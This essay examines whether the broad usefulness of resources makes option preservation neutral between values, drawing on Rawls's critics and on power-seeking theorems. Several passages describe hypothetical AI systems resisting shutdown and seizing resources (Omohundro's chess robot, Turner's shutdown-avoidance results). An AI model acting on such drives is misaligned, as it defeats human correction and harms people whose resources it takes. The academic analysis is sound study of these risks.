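# Does the usefulness of resources for almost any goal make option preservation neutral between values?

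## What the reply claims and what it must prove

Option preservation is the policy of keeping many futures reachable now and choosing among them later. Its supporters usually propose it for the transition to advanced AI, when a few decisions could fix the distribution of power or society's guiding values for a very long time. They advise humanity to avoid committing itself during this period and to settle its ultimate values afterwards through reflection, in which people revise their values with better information before acting on them.

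The policy appeals most to people who are unsure what they ultimately want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential statement of it in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Bostrom suggested that our present understanding of value may be confused, and that we may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. If so, Bostrom argued, there is great option value in preserving humanity's ability to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly. Plausibly, Bostrom added, the best way to do this is to ensure that a future humanity has great powers and is disposed to use them wisely.

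Economists have a related idea, which the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, calls quasi-option value: what a decision-maker gains in information by putting off a step that nobody can undo. It arises only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and some prospect of learning more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who helped to introduce the idea in 1974, had in mind a stretch of wilderness that someone might develop. Waiting is worth something there even to a person who does not mind risk, because next year's information may show that the land was worth more wild. Arrow and Fisher's decision-maker keeps the option by leaving the land alone. Bostrom's humanity keeps it by having great powers, and most of the dispute comes from that difference. (Some doubt that the option is real at all: *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* makes the case that people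 in the worst futures would be unable or unwilling to use it.)

A town council, for example, learns of an uninhabited valley just beyond the town's border. One member wants farms there, another wants a reservoir, a third wants to sell the timber to pay for a hospital, and a fourth wants the valley to stay wild. They cannot agree, and a neighboring town has begun to take an interest. The council could claim the valley now and decide later how to use it. To secure the claim, it would have to build a road, post wardens and levy a tax.

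### The charge

Critics answer that "keeping our options open" describes only the council's reasons for taking a valley, not the act itself. They argue that option preservation in practice means acquiring resources and control, and that a policy of acquisition already favors some values over others.

The charge has some basis in how theorists treat resources and options. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists keeping one's options open with resources and information among the things other writers have thought useful for almost any purpose, and suggests that many or all of them are forms of power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reviews mathematical models in which power is roughly the ability to reach valuable states later on, so an agent gains power simply by keeping its options open. But Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*,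 considers what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose, and finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later but none towards acquiring resources. Gallow allows that the two biases may overlap in a particular decision without being the same thing.

Outsiders also have reason to be suspicious because they cannot see motives. Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to do things that greatly increase their power, such as raising money and gaining influence in governments and companies. Ngo does not accuse them of selfishness, and grants that nobody gets anything done without seeking some power. But selfish people would often do the same things, so observers tend to ignore the stated reasons and look at the effect on the balance of power. The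 neighboring town would probably see the council's wardens the same way.

The charge does not fit every version of the policy. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests postponing irreversible decisions in several ways, including a temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there. It also suggests that major treaties should lapse unless governments reauthorize them. The two towns could likewise agree that neither will claim the valley for ten years. A council that signed such a pact would keep its options open without acquiring anything, so it would not need the defense that follows.

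### The reply in four premises

That defense is the usefulness reply. Its proponents grant that option preservation often gathers resources, and answer that this is nearly neutral between values because resources help almost any final goal. (A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake and not as a means.) The farmer, the dam-builder and the hospital's patron can all do more with the valley than without it, so why should they not secure it first and argue afterwards? In this short form the reply rests on a single observation about usefulness. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

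1. Resources help almost any final goal.
2. Whoever holds unwanted resources can discard them.
3. Acquiring the resources costs no value much.
4. The way the holders acquired the resources does not distort their later choice among values.

Hence securing resources prejudges little.

"Prejudges little" can mean two things. A policy has neutrality of aim if nobody adopts it to favor particular values, and neutrality of effect if it leaves all values with equally good prospects. The council may sincerely aim to be neutral, but the road it cuts still ruins the valley for the member who wanted it wild. Sincerity does not answer the critics, because they object to the policy's effects.

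Neutrality of effect is also very demanding. The wild valley and the farm did not have equal prospects before the council acted, and doing nothing would also have effects. A defender of the reply has to mean something looser, such as that the claim leaves no value much worse off than it would otherwise have been.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the premises. Suppose the council has two members, a farmer and a preserver, who each score the outcome from 0 to 1. If the council does nothing, there is an even chance that the neighboring town opens a quarry. Otherwise the valley stays wild. The preserver's expected score is then 0.5 and the farmer's is 0. If the council instead claims the valley without cost or damage, keeps the neighbors out, and gives each member an even chance of winning the later vote, both expect 0.5, so the farmer gains and the preserver loses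 nothing.

Suppose, though, that the road does so much damage that even a preserved valley scores only 0.4. The preserver's expected score then falls to 0.2. It would also be 0.2 without the road if owning the valley changed the council so that the preserver won the vote only one time in five. But if the neighbors would otherwise have been certain to open their quarry, the preserver would have started from 0, and claiming the valley would be an improvement even with the damaging road. The verdict on the policy therefore depends on its costs, on what happens to the holders, and on what would have happened otherwise, none of which can be inferred from the general usefulness of land.

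The numbers also exclude the neighbors, who wanted a quarry and have no vote. So a claim on resources can be neutral among the values of the people who make it and still be bad for the values of everyone else.

### Where premise 1 comes from

Premise 1 began as a warning from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper for a conference held in 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", including a drive to acquire resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk at the same conference, uses the example of a robot with the seemingly harmless goal of playing chess. The robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so a powerful one would resist being switched off, and it would also try to steal resources. Omohundro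 said that space, time, free energy and matter help with almost all goals, and that such a system has no built-in concern for whom it hurts in getting them.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. The thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. Bostrom defined a convergent instrumental value as one whose attainment "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of goals and situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such values. He credited Omohundro but disliked the word "drive", because people have no drive to file their tax returns even though filing them serves almost everyone's purposes.

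Bostrom argues that resources are useful for almost any goal because mature technology can turn matter and energy into almost anything, including more computation, more living beings and stronger defenses. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to plan better and to guard what it cared about. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep using extra resources to check that it had made 32, provided it gave up nothing that mattered to it by doing so. That condition matters for the usefulness reply because it raises the question of what an agent gives up, which premise 3 is meant to settle.

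The word "almost" also matters, because it allows for exceptions. Bostrom mentions renouncing material acquisitiveness among the final values that a designer might give a machine, and a footnote allows for agents whose values require them to abstain from developing certain technologies. The council member who wants the valley wild has similar values. Theorems about whether more resources widen what an agent can achieve bear on how large this exception is, and so does the debate in political philosophy over John Rawls's "primary goods", things that a rational person presumably wants whatever else they want.

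Omohundro and Bostrom both saw the usefulness of resources as a cause for alarm, whereas defenders of option preservation find it reassuring. The two views are compatible only up to a point. If nearly everyone can use the valley, nearly everyone has a reason to compete for it, and the council's claim shuts everyone else out.

### Owning things and controlling people

The critics' charge covers control as well as resources, and premise 1 is much easier to defend for resources. The valley is uninhabited, so nobody loses a home when the council claims it. But the wardens' job is to tell other people where they may not go. Control over people reduces their control over themselves, and anyone who values self-government will count that as a loss whatever the controller later decides to do.

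In practice, the one can lead to the other. Ngo warns that people who think it is their job to "ensure" a good outcome are drawn towards controlling others, who might otherwise be unreasonable enough to spoil the plan. In an example from Forethought, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but the loss of diversity and the increase in authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. The control would do more harm than good in this case, even though its purpose was to keep humanity's future open. Giving up resources also doesn't always mean giving up control. A ban on settling space leaves the resources where they are, but someone has to enforce it against people who want to go.

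### Discarding, acquiring and choosing

Premise 2 assumes what economists call free disposal, which means that whoever holds unwanted resources can discard them and be no worse off than if they had never held them. Where this holds, having more can never hurt. Gallow points out that this is a weak claim, since birthday candles that cost nothing are useful in the same sense. Gallow also gives reasons to doubt that having more options is always harmless. Choosing from a longer list takes more effort, and an agent with more options than its neighbors may attract resentment and competition. The council could give up its claim after ten years, but the road would still be there, and the quarrel with the next town might continue. A single clear counterexample is enough to show that free disposal is not a general truth, though it takes more than one to show that the exceptions are common or serious.

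Premise 3 concerns the step from a resource being useful to have to an agent trying to get it. Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's definition conflates. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. The second does not follow from the first, because agents have several goals at once. For example, money would help with many of Thorstad's aims, but Thorstad would not rob a bank for it even with a guarantee of getting away. Gallow makes the same distinction, with the example that being a billionaire would be useful but is not worth the time it would take to become one.

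Both philosophers' point also applies to option preservation, although they are arguing about what AI systems are likely to do and a defender of option preservation need not predict anybody's behavior. Premise 1 is a version of Goal Realization and doesn't cover what an agent must give up to acquire resources, so premise 3 needs its own support. Bostrom concedes that acquisition can require too great a sacrifice, for example when an agent lacks the technology to gather resources easily or faces rivals of similar strength. Decision theory can help identify which goals make acquisition worthwhile. Models of competition are also relevant to the premise, since a race for resources may disadvantage values that require leaving things unused.

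Premise 4 is about the holders. By the time the council votes, it will have spent ten years collecting the tax and paying the wardens, and some of its members may have come to like owning the valley. Bostrom's list of convergent means adds a further concern, because it includes preserving one's present final goals. An agent is more likely to achieve its goals if it keeps them, so it has a reason to stop anyone from altering them. Gallow rejects most of the list but accepts this item. A holder who reasons this way will use new resources partly to protect the values they already had, though reflection is supposed to keep those values open to revision.

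It is unclear how far this applies to people. Bostrom observes that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those values are. People drawn to option preservation are unsure of their values almost by definition. Whether they would stay unsure after years of holding wealth and power is an empirical question, and the most direct evidence comes from psychologists' studies of the rich and the powerful. For AI systems that gather resources on people's behalf, the corresponding evidence comes from experiments on what such systems do when told to keep options open.

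## The argument from all-purpose goods in political philosophy

Political philosophers debated an argument similar to the usefulness reply long before anyone applied that reply to advanced AI. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls claimed that people who knew nothing about their own values could still agree on principles for a just society, because they would all want the same all-purpose means. Within two years, several critics replied that those means suit some values better than others.

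### Choosing without knowing one's own values

Rawls asked which principles people behind a "veil of ignorance" would choose for the main institutions of their society. They would know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents or conception of the good, which is Rawls's phrase for a person's view of what makes a life worth living. The veil is meant to make the choice fair, because someone who knew they were talented would hold out for terms that rewarded talent. Behind the veil, everyone reasons from the same position, so they have nothing to bargain over.

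People who don't know what they want seem to have no reason to prefer one society to another. Rawls addressed this problem with all-purpose means, which he called primary goods. His list covers rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. Behind the veil of ignorance, each person tries to secure as large a share of these goods as possible, which gives them a basis for ranking societies.

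Anyone who wants to keep humanity's options open is in a similar position to Rawls's choosers. The choosers have values they can't see, while humanity's values are supposed to be unsettled, but the advice in both cases is to start by securing means that are useful for almost any goal.

Rawls admitted that when the veil of ignorance lifts, some people may find that for religious or other reasons they do not want more primary goods. He still thought it rational to aim for a larger share behind the veil, because "they are not compelled to accept more if they do not wish to". He added, "nor does a person suffer from a greater liberty". Both claims assume free disposal, the first for goods and the second for choices. If that assumption holds, aiming for a larger share leaves nobody worse off.

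Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, points out that Rawls's choosers have to assume that nobody in ordinary life holds a preference that conflicts with wanting more primary goods and outweighs it. If some people do, then more is not always better, and the veil prevents the choosers from knowing when it is. Rawls said that he placed no restrictions on people's values except that they form rational long-term plans. On Kis's reading, he had also placed a severe restriction on them without stating it.

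### Giving away a share and giving away a society

Thomas Nagel made the best-known objection in a review, *Rawls on Justice* (1973). He argued that primary goods are not equally valuable for every conception of the good. They are very useful to people who each want to follow their own plan without interference, but less useful to someone who thinks a good life is possible only in a particular kind of society, such as one whose members work together to develop certain human capacities, or one with certain economic relations between people. Nagel concluded that Rawls's theory had a strong individualistic bias.

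Schwartz's *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973) gives the example of a socialist. As Piper summarizes it in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, the people behind the veil of ignorance prefer more primary goods to fewer, and by choosing on that basis they help create a society founded on a preference for more wealth. One of them then discovers that she is a socialist and finds such a society unacceptable.

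Rawls's remark that people are not compelled to accept more does not help her. She can give away her income, but she will still live under institutions designed to raise incomes, among people who organize their lives around them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she scores her possible lives from 0 to 1. In a cooperative society where everyone has 4 units of wealth, her life scores 0.7. In a richer society where everyone has 10 units, it scores 0.3, or 0.4 if she gives 6 of them away. Free disposal holds within the richer society, since discarding wealth makes her better off, but it can't return her to 0.7 because she still lives in that society. Free disposal only compares larger and smaller shares within one society, so it can't supply the comparison between societies that Rawls's argument needs.

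The same is true of Nagel's dissenters, who may have an even harder time because they need other people's participation. A large enough share of wealth might buy them land for a commune, but not a whole society that worked as they wanted.

Michael Teitelman made a related complaint a year earlier in *The Limits of Individualism* (1972). He thought Rawls's derivation of individualistic principles was circular, because Rawls had built an individualistic picture of human nature into his description of the people behind the veil.

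Kis develops the charge with two imaginary societies, both of which protect basic rights. One relies on private property, markets and associations that people join and leave at will. In the other, relatives and neighbors have overlapping claims on the same property, owe each other open-ended help, and belong to groups they were born into. Rawls thought that self-respect rests on equal rights and freely formed associations, a view that favors the first society. A communalist thinks that self-respect should rest on belonging and tradition. Giving the communalist more of the goods on Rawls's list does not settle this disagreement, because it is about what the list should include.

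Piper notes that these critics all treat Rawls's choosers as continuing people who will live in the society they choose and may come to regret it. One might object that nobody is actually behind a veil, so nobody discovers afterwards that they chose badly. Whether the critics read Rawls fairly is debatable, but people who preserve options plainly do live with the results and may regret them. A citizen who thinks the council's town should have stayed small and poor can refuse her share of the proceeds from the valley, but she still has to live in the town that the project has created.

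The objection these cases raise does not apply to a large class of resources. If people receive a windfall without having to reorganize their lives, someone who dislikes it may be able to ignore it. The objection applies where people must build institutions to produce or hold the resources, which is more likely in larger projects.

### Free choices from an uneven start

The philosopher Will Kymlicka defended Rawls in *Liberal Individualism and Liberal Neutrality* (1989). Kymlicka argued that socialists who can't persuade enough people that their way of life is worthwhile will struggle to gather the resources for a socialist community. He attributed this difficulty to the judgments other people have freely made, not to bias in the list of goods.

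Kis answers that people in an established market society can choose only whether to join a small communal project surrounded by markets, not whether to live in a wholly communal society. The small project may offer its members far fewer opportunities than a wholly communal society would, so people could reasonably turn it down and still prefer the communal society.

The fact that communal societies have often turned into market ones doesn't help either, since Kis describes how this could happen without anybody choosing it. In a village that lives by reciprocal gifts, a few families with a good harvest sell their surplus instead of sharing it. Each expects the others to keep giving, so that it can still get help when its own crop fails. But too many families do the same, so the gifts stop and those with a bad harvest have to borrow. The villagers make this change without coercion, but also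 without comparing the two arrangements and choosing the new one.

Kis thinks the communalists are wrong to want constitutional limits on ownership, and objects only that Kymlicka's defense is circular. The same objection applies to the plan of gathering resources now and letting people choose their values freely later, because a free choice made within a society organized around acquisition would not show that organizing it that way had been neutral.

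### Saving for a change of mind

Allen Buchanan's *Revisability and Rational Choice* (1975) is the defense of Rawls that comes closest to option preservation. Buchanan started from the premise that a person's conception of the good is as fallible as a scientific theory, so it is rational to stay open to criticism and to make sure that one could act on a new conception if one adopted it. Freedom of speech helps people criticize their conceptions, and wealth helps them act on new ones because it is a maximally flexible asset. A rational person should therefore want more primary goods even if those goods are of no use to their present values.

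Kis accepts that people should admit they might be wrong, but denies that this commits them to Buchanan's goods. He imagines a traditionalist who fears that too much public scrutiny would destroy the tradition that gives life its meaning. Such a person can be willing to revise their beliefs but think discussion among a few wise people is a better way to do it than free speech for everyone.

Kis also imagines an ascetic who works hard and gives away everything beyond bare subsistence, because there is so much misery in the world. By Buchanan's argument, he should put some money aside in case he becomes a hedonist in old age. But any money he saves is money he doesn't give to people who need it now. For him, saving is a decision against his present convictions, and he would be ashamed of the person he was saving for.

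I'd rather be precise about how much this proves: 

the ascetic's case shows that saving is not neutral between convictions, which is less than showing that it is unreasonable. Kis writes as though the ascetic must either hold his convictions firmly and give everything away, or abandon them. Most people are somewhere in between, and a person with real doubts has some reason to save. Buchanan's argument works for people who are unsure of their values, and it works less well the surer they are.

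Some people even have reason to close options rather than preserve them. Kis recalls Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman who will inherit a large estate and means to give it to the peasants. He expects to have grown conservative by then and does not trust his later self with the choice, so he signs the land away in advance, in a document that only his wife can revoke.

### The same goods in different hands

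In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), the economist Kenneth Arrow raised another difficulty, which arises even for people who want more of everything on the list. He imagined one person who is content with water and soy flour and another who is desperate without old claret and plovers' eggs. By Rawls's measure, they are equally well off if they have the same income. Arrow added a more serious example, a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 worth of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as anyone else, and asked whether an equal income would make this person equal.

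Amartya Sen made the same point in a 1979 lecture, *Equality of What?*. A disabled person may have the same primary goods as everyone else and be able to do far less with them. Sen thought Rawls should have focused on what goods do for people rather than on the goods themselves, and proposed comparing people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. In *Liberalism and Capabilities*, Lehning (1990), who defends the neutrality of the state, prefers Sen's account of the conditions for neutrality to Rawls's.

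Rawls's answer to the claret drinker was that citizens are responsible for their aims and can adjust them to what they may reasonably expect. This answer does not cover the haemophiliac, and Rawls set such cases aside by assuming that everyone's needs fall within a normal range.

Arrow and Sen argued that equal resources do unequal good for people with different bodily needs, though neither denied that more money would help the haemophiliac. The same applies to people or agents with different values, since resources may help almost any goal and still help some goals far more than others. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips gains very little from a second planet, while an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible might double its prospects. This difference need not hurt the first agent if the two never meet, but it could matter a good deal if they compete.

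Arrow also noticed that with more than one primary good, someone has to decide how much of one is worth how much of another. He thought this was in principle as hard as comparing people's happiness, the problem primary goods were supposed to avoid. Defending option preservation by saying that no value loses much from it raises a similar problem, since people with different values will measure the loss differently. Kis asks whether an individualist in a communal society is worse off than a communalist in an individualist one, and finds that the answer depends on which of them is right about self-respect.

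A better list of all-purpose goods would not answer every objection. The legal philosopher Bruce Ackerman imagined "manna", a resource that anyone can divide at will and turn into any physical object they desire. Bostrom's claims about mature technology make resources sound rather like manna. Kis objects that real people hold bundles of particular things that they can't freely convert. He adds that anyone who set out to maximize manna would have to give up a basic liberty whenever they could get enough manna in return. Schwartz's socialist would still object to a society devoted to getting more manna, whatever it can be turned into.

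### Choices that nobody can hand back

Rawls also claimed that nobody suffers from a greater liberty. Gerald Dworkin questioned claims of this kind in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982). Some of the drawbacks he described are familiar, such as the time and information a decision takes. Responsibility is a less obvious one, because a person who could have chosen otherwise is answerable for the result and may face pressure to choose as others think a responsible person would.

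Dworkin's example was prenatal testing for genetic conditions. Before the tests existed, nobody could hold parents responsible for having a child with such a condition. Now that they exist, parents who decline them may be blamed, and may blame themselves. A couple who would have preferred not to have the choice can't get rid of it by refusing the test.

So free disposal can fail for a single option, even without a change as sweeping as the one that troubled Schwartz's socialist. But the harm usually depends on other people knowing about the option and having views about it, and many parents are glad to have the tests. Dworkin was arguing against the claim that more choice is always better, and his examples do not show that it is usually worse.

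Holding an option may create pressure to use it. Before the council claims the valley, nobody blames it for failing to sell the timber to pay for a hospital. Afterwards, the council must defend leaving the trees standing to the sick every year. It could bind itself never to sell, but that would give up the option.

### Rawls's answers

Part of Rawls's reply to his critics in *Fairness to Goodness* (1975) concerned wealth, which he understood broadly as legal command over the means of meeting human needs and interests. Groups and individuals both need such means, and wanting enough of them is different from wanting to be rich. He had already said in *A Theory of Justice* that a just society need not be wealthy, and that beyond some point great wealth is more likely to be a hindrance.

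This somewhat weakens Schwartz's example, since a society could follow Rawls's principles without worshiping money. But the problem remains, because Rawls still judged institutions partly by the income and wealth their worst-off members can expect. A socialist who thinks people would live better with less can object only by appealing to another good on the list, such as self-respect, and Kis's communalist disputes Rawls's account of self-respect too.

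Rawls also conceded that some ways of life would do better than others under his principles, but denied that this made the principles unfair, because a just society gives ways of life a fair opportunity to establish themselves. He doubted whether anyone should regret the passing of a way of life that could not keep its followers under equal freedom and mutual toleration.

From 1980, Rawls explicitly tied primary goods to a conception of the person, and stopped presenting them as a finding about what people happen to want. On this view, citizens are free and equal people who can act from a sense of justice and can form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. Primary goods are what they need to develop and use these two capacities.

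The terms "neutrality of aim" and "neutrality of effect" come from Rawls's later work. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), he set out to correct several misunderstandings, including the idea that his view was arbitrarily biased in favor of individualism. Lehning reports that Rawls now described the state's aim as giving citizens an equal opportunity to advance any "permissible" conception of the good, meaning any that respects the principles of justice. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he gave up neutrality of effect altogether, arguing that a society's basic institutions are bound to influence which views last and win followers, and that trying to cancel out that influence is futile. He was also more willing than before to regret the losses, and agreed with Isaiah Berlin that there is no social world without loss.

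Defenders of option preservation can fairly borrow the point that no arrangement is neutral in effect, but some arrangements are more uneven than others. One may make a minority's way of life somewhat harder to follow, while another ends it permanently. Nor does the point justify an arrangement by itself, since a conqueror who imposes a state religion could make it too. Rawls could accept uneven effects because he had an independent argument that the institutions producing them were just.

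### Whether the same retreat is open to option preservation

Rawls's later argument is addressed to citizens of constitutional democracies, who he thought already shared certain ideas about freedom and equality. Kis thinks this gives up too much, because a theory that starts from those ideas can no longer be used to show why constitutional democracy is better than its rivals. Option preservation would lose even more by starting from them, because its defenders want to advise humanity as a whole, which has no agreed conception of the person, and to do so before it has settled its ultimate values. The policy is also supposed to keep open the choice between rival political systems.

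Rawls's account of how agreement would come about is also uncomfortable. As Kis reconstructs it, people who live under democratic institutions absorb the political ideas behind them, and when those ideas clash with their religious or ethical views, the religious or ethical views give way. Over time, only views compatible with democracy survive. A defender of option preservation might similarly predict that objections to gathering resources would fade once people had lived with the results. Even if they did fade, that would be evidence that the policy had changed people's values, which is what its critics fear.

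Defenders might do better with a thinner conception of the person, on which people are capable of revising their values and have an interest in being able to do so. Many people would accept this, especially those who are unsure what they want. Others would not, such as a believer who thinks the truth has been revealed and regards further inquiry as a temptation. Defenders could then make the more modest claim that their policy is nearly neutral among people who want to keep revising their values. They would still have to answer Schwartz's objection, since people who are willing to revise their values may disagree about what sort of society to do it in.

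Even if this argument succeeded completely, it would not settle who should hold the resources. Rawls wanted everyone to have equal basic liberties, and allowed inequalities of wealth only where they benefited the worst-off. Someone behind the veil of ignorance does not know whether they will live in the council's town or the one next door, so the usefulness of valleys gives them no reason to let the council take this one and shut the neighbors out. They would have more reason to support an arrangement that gave both towns a share of the valley and a say in its future, though a citizen who wanted no part in the project would still have to live beside whatever the towns built.

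## Theorems about having more resources

Rawls's critics described a socialist and an ascetic whom extra resources would not help, but a few examples can't show how common such people are. Several theorists have approached that question by proving theorems about all possible values. Most wanted to predict how advanced AI systems would behave, but their theorems are also the most exact versions of premise 1, the claim that resources help almost any final goal.

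### Counting rankings

Suppose the council can either give the valley to a trust that will keep it wild forever, or build a road and decide later between farms and a reservoir. The road would spoil the wilderness. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes, and wilderness comes first in two of them. If all six rankings are equally likely, the road leads to the best outcome with probability 2/3.

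If the road leads to k outcomes, the probability that one of them is the best is k/(k+1), because each of the k+1 outcomes has the same chance of being the best. With nine outcomes it is 90%, and with 99 it is 99%. These figures depend only on the number of outcomes, so counting wheat farms and dairy farms separately would change them. They support the usefulness reply only where the road leads to many more outcomes than the trust does. With k = 2, a third of the rankings favor the trust, which is too many to dismiss as an exception.

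A count of rankings also leaves out how much anyone gains or loses. Suppose each outcome's score is a random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. On average, the wild valley scores 1/2 and the better of the farms and the reservoir scores 2/3, so the road raises the average score. Among people who rank wilderness first, however, the wild valley scores 3/4 on average and the next-best outcome scores 1/2. These people lose 1/4 on average from the road, while everyone else gains 3/8.

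Adding outcomes makes this loss smaller as well as rarer. With 99 outcomes on the road, people who rank wilderness first lose only 1/101 on average, because one of the 99 will probably suit them almost as well. This is about the most favorable case for the usefulness reply, and it depends on the scores being independent. The scores of a preserver who dislikes roads are not independent, because that dislike lowers all 99 of them.

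*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) applies the same counting argument to the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose he scores death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0. Swapping death's score with either fruit's makes it best to go right. The same two swaps work for any scoring that favors death, so each such scoring has two rearrangements that favor survival.

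Their general theorem covers any decision-maker whose choice depends on adjustable settings, such as the scores in this example. Suppose that every setting that leads to a choice from a small set of outcomes has n rearrangements that lead to a choice from a larger set, and that no two of these rearrangements are the same. Then at least n times as many settings lead to a choice from the larger set as from the small one. The decision-maker doesn't have to choose well. In one of their examples, it reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1.

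The theorem requires that changing the settings can change the choice. Turner and Tadepalli contrast this with a "stubborn" decision-maker, which picks death whatever its settings. Some restraint values work similarly. A council member who would refuse to build the road wherever it led is not comparing destinations, so rearranging their scores would not change her vote. The theorem does not apply to her, however many outcomes the road might lead to.

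### Power as an average

The council makes only one or two choices, but a civilization or an AI system keeps acting for a long time. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved related results for long sequences of choices in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021.

The theorems use a standard model called a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite number of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another. A reward function assigns each state a number, its reward, which an agent collects when it visits that state. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects the highest possible total.

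Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and let each reward function stand for a goal. The power of a state s is then roughly the average, over many reward functions, of the best total an agent could collect from there. In full:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward of state s, and V(s) is the highest total reward that an agent starting there can expect. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for being in s, so it doesn't reflect the agent's control over the future. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the difference to a per-step value, since totals would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

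Suppose again that every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end with reward r, the agent collects r forever, for a total of r/(1 − γ). The formula reduces this total to r, so the dead end's power is the average of r, which is 1/2. If the agent can instead stay where it is or move to a neighboring state and remain there, it can choose the state with the higher reward, and the power of its current state is 2/3. These are the same averages as in the valley. If the agent can visit the neighboring state but has to come back after each visit, the power of its current state is between 7/12 and 2/3, depending on γ.

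The result depends on which reward functions go into the average. If only the dead end carries any reward, the dead end has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for comparisons that hold for "most" reward functions. To define "most", they take any reward function, or any probability distribution over reward functions, and reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way. State A has at least as much power as state B for most distributions if, whatever the starting distribution, the reassigned versions that give A more power are at least as numerous as those that give B more power.

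"Most" here means at least half of the votes, excluding ties, which is much weaker than the "almost any" in premise 1.

The main theorem is that states with more options have more power in this sense. An option here is how often a given policy takes the agent through each state. Suppose state A's options include a copy of state B's, made by swapping the labels of certain pairs of states. Then A has at least as much power as B for most distributions, and if A has another option that is best for some goal, the reverse claim is false. The proof uses the same swap to turn each distribution that gives B more power into a different one that gives A more power, so the first kind can't outnumber the second.

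A companion theorem covers choices in which each action leads to a region that the agent can't otherwise reach. If one region contains a copy of the other, then for most reward functions, entering it is at least as likely to be optimal as entering the other. Turner and colleagues infer that agents optimizing their long-run average reward would tend to avoid being switched off, because that leads to a single final state and there are usually many others available.

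In a blog post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner strengthened the "at least half" result. If staying alive leaves an agent n times as many options as dying does, survival is optimal for at least n/(n+1) of the relabeled versions. With two possible endings for an agent that dies and 51 for one that lives, the proportion is at least 25/26, and Turner conjectured that the true proportion was at least 51/53. In a note added in 2023, he called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment", the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. His reasons were that real systems do not follow optimal policies and that the rewards used in training are not goals.

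Those reasons count against using the theorems to predict what AI systems will do. They weaken the usefulness reply less, because it does not depend on such predictions. But Thorstad doubts that relabeled goals tell us much about the goals an agent is likely to have, and this doubt is a difficulty for both the predictions and the reply.

### Where power and usefulness come apart

Turner and colleagues show that this definition of power does not guarantee that more power is better for most goals. In a small environment they constructed, going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with power 2/3. Yet north is the best move for only a third of reward functions, and northeast is best for the other two-thirds. This can happen because power averages how well each goal can be achieved, while the proportion of goals for which a move is best depends only on how many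 are better achieved that way, however slightly.

The definition also assumes that the agent knows how to use its options. Turner and colleagues point out that under some policy, the reader buys the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that the reader has the power to win the lottery. In their example, an agent with an astronomical number of possible actions can go left to a state with two easily found outcomes, or right to a state with three, two of which each depend on a single action that the agent would almost never discover. Going right gives more power in theory, but an agent still learning about its environment has more usable power on the left.

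People who want to preserve options are in a similar position, since they expect reflection to reveal which outcomes are worth pursuing and how to reach them. The civilization that has to look after resources in the meantime may get little use from them, even if they would be very useful to a wiser one.

A bigger gap for premise 1 is that these theorems are about options, not resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources when γ is close to 1. One of their illustrations suggests that keeping options open can conflict with acquiring resources. A robot crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it leaves fewer options. Building the council's road is much like breaking the vase. If nobody can restore the wilderness afterwards, the council may keep more options by leaving the valley alone,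 as Arrow and Fisher's decision-maker does.

### Resources in a universe of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model resources explicitly. They divide a universe into regions. At each step, an agent distributes its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has allocated there. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent scores a plan by adding up the values it gives to the final state of each region, and it always follows the plan with the highest total.

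The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that gives back whatever it uses and yields something extra. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind investments such as solar panels, which take energy to make but later produce more than they took. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start with.

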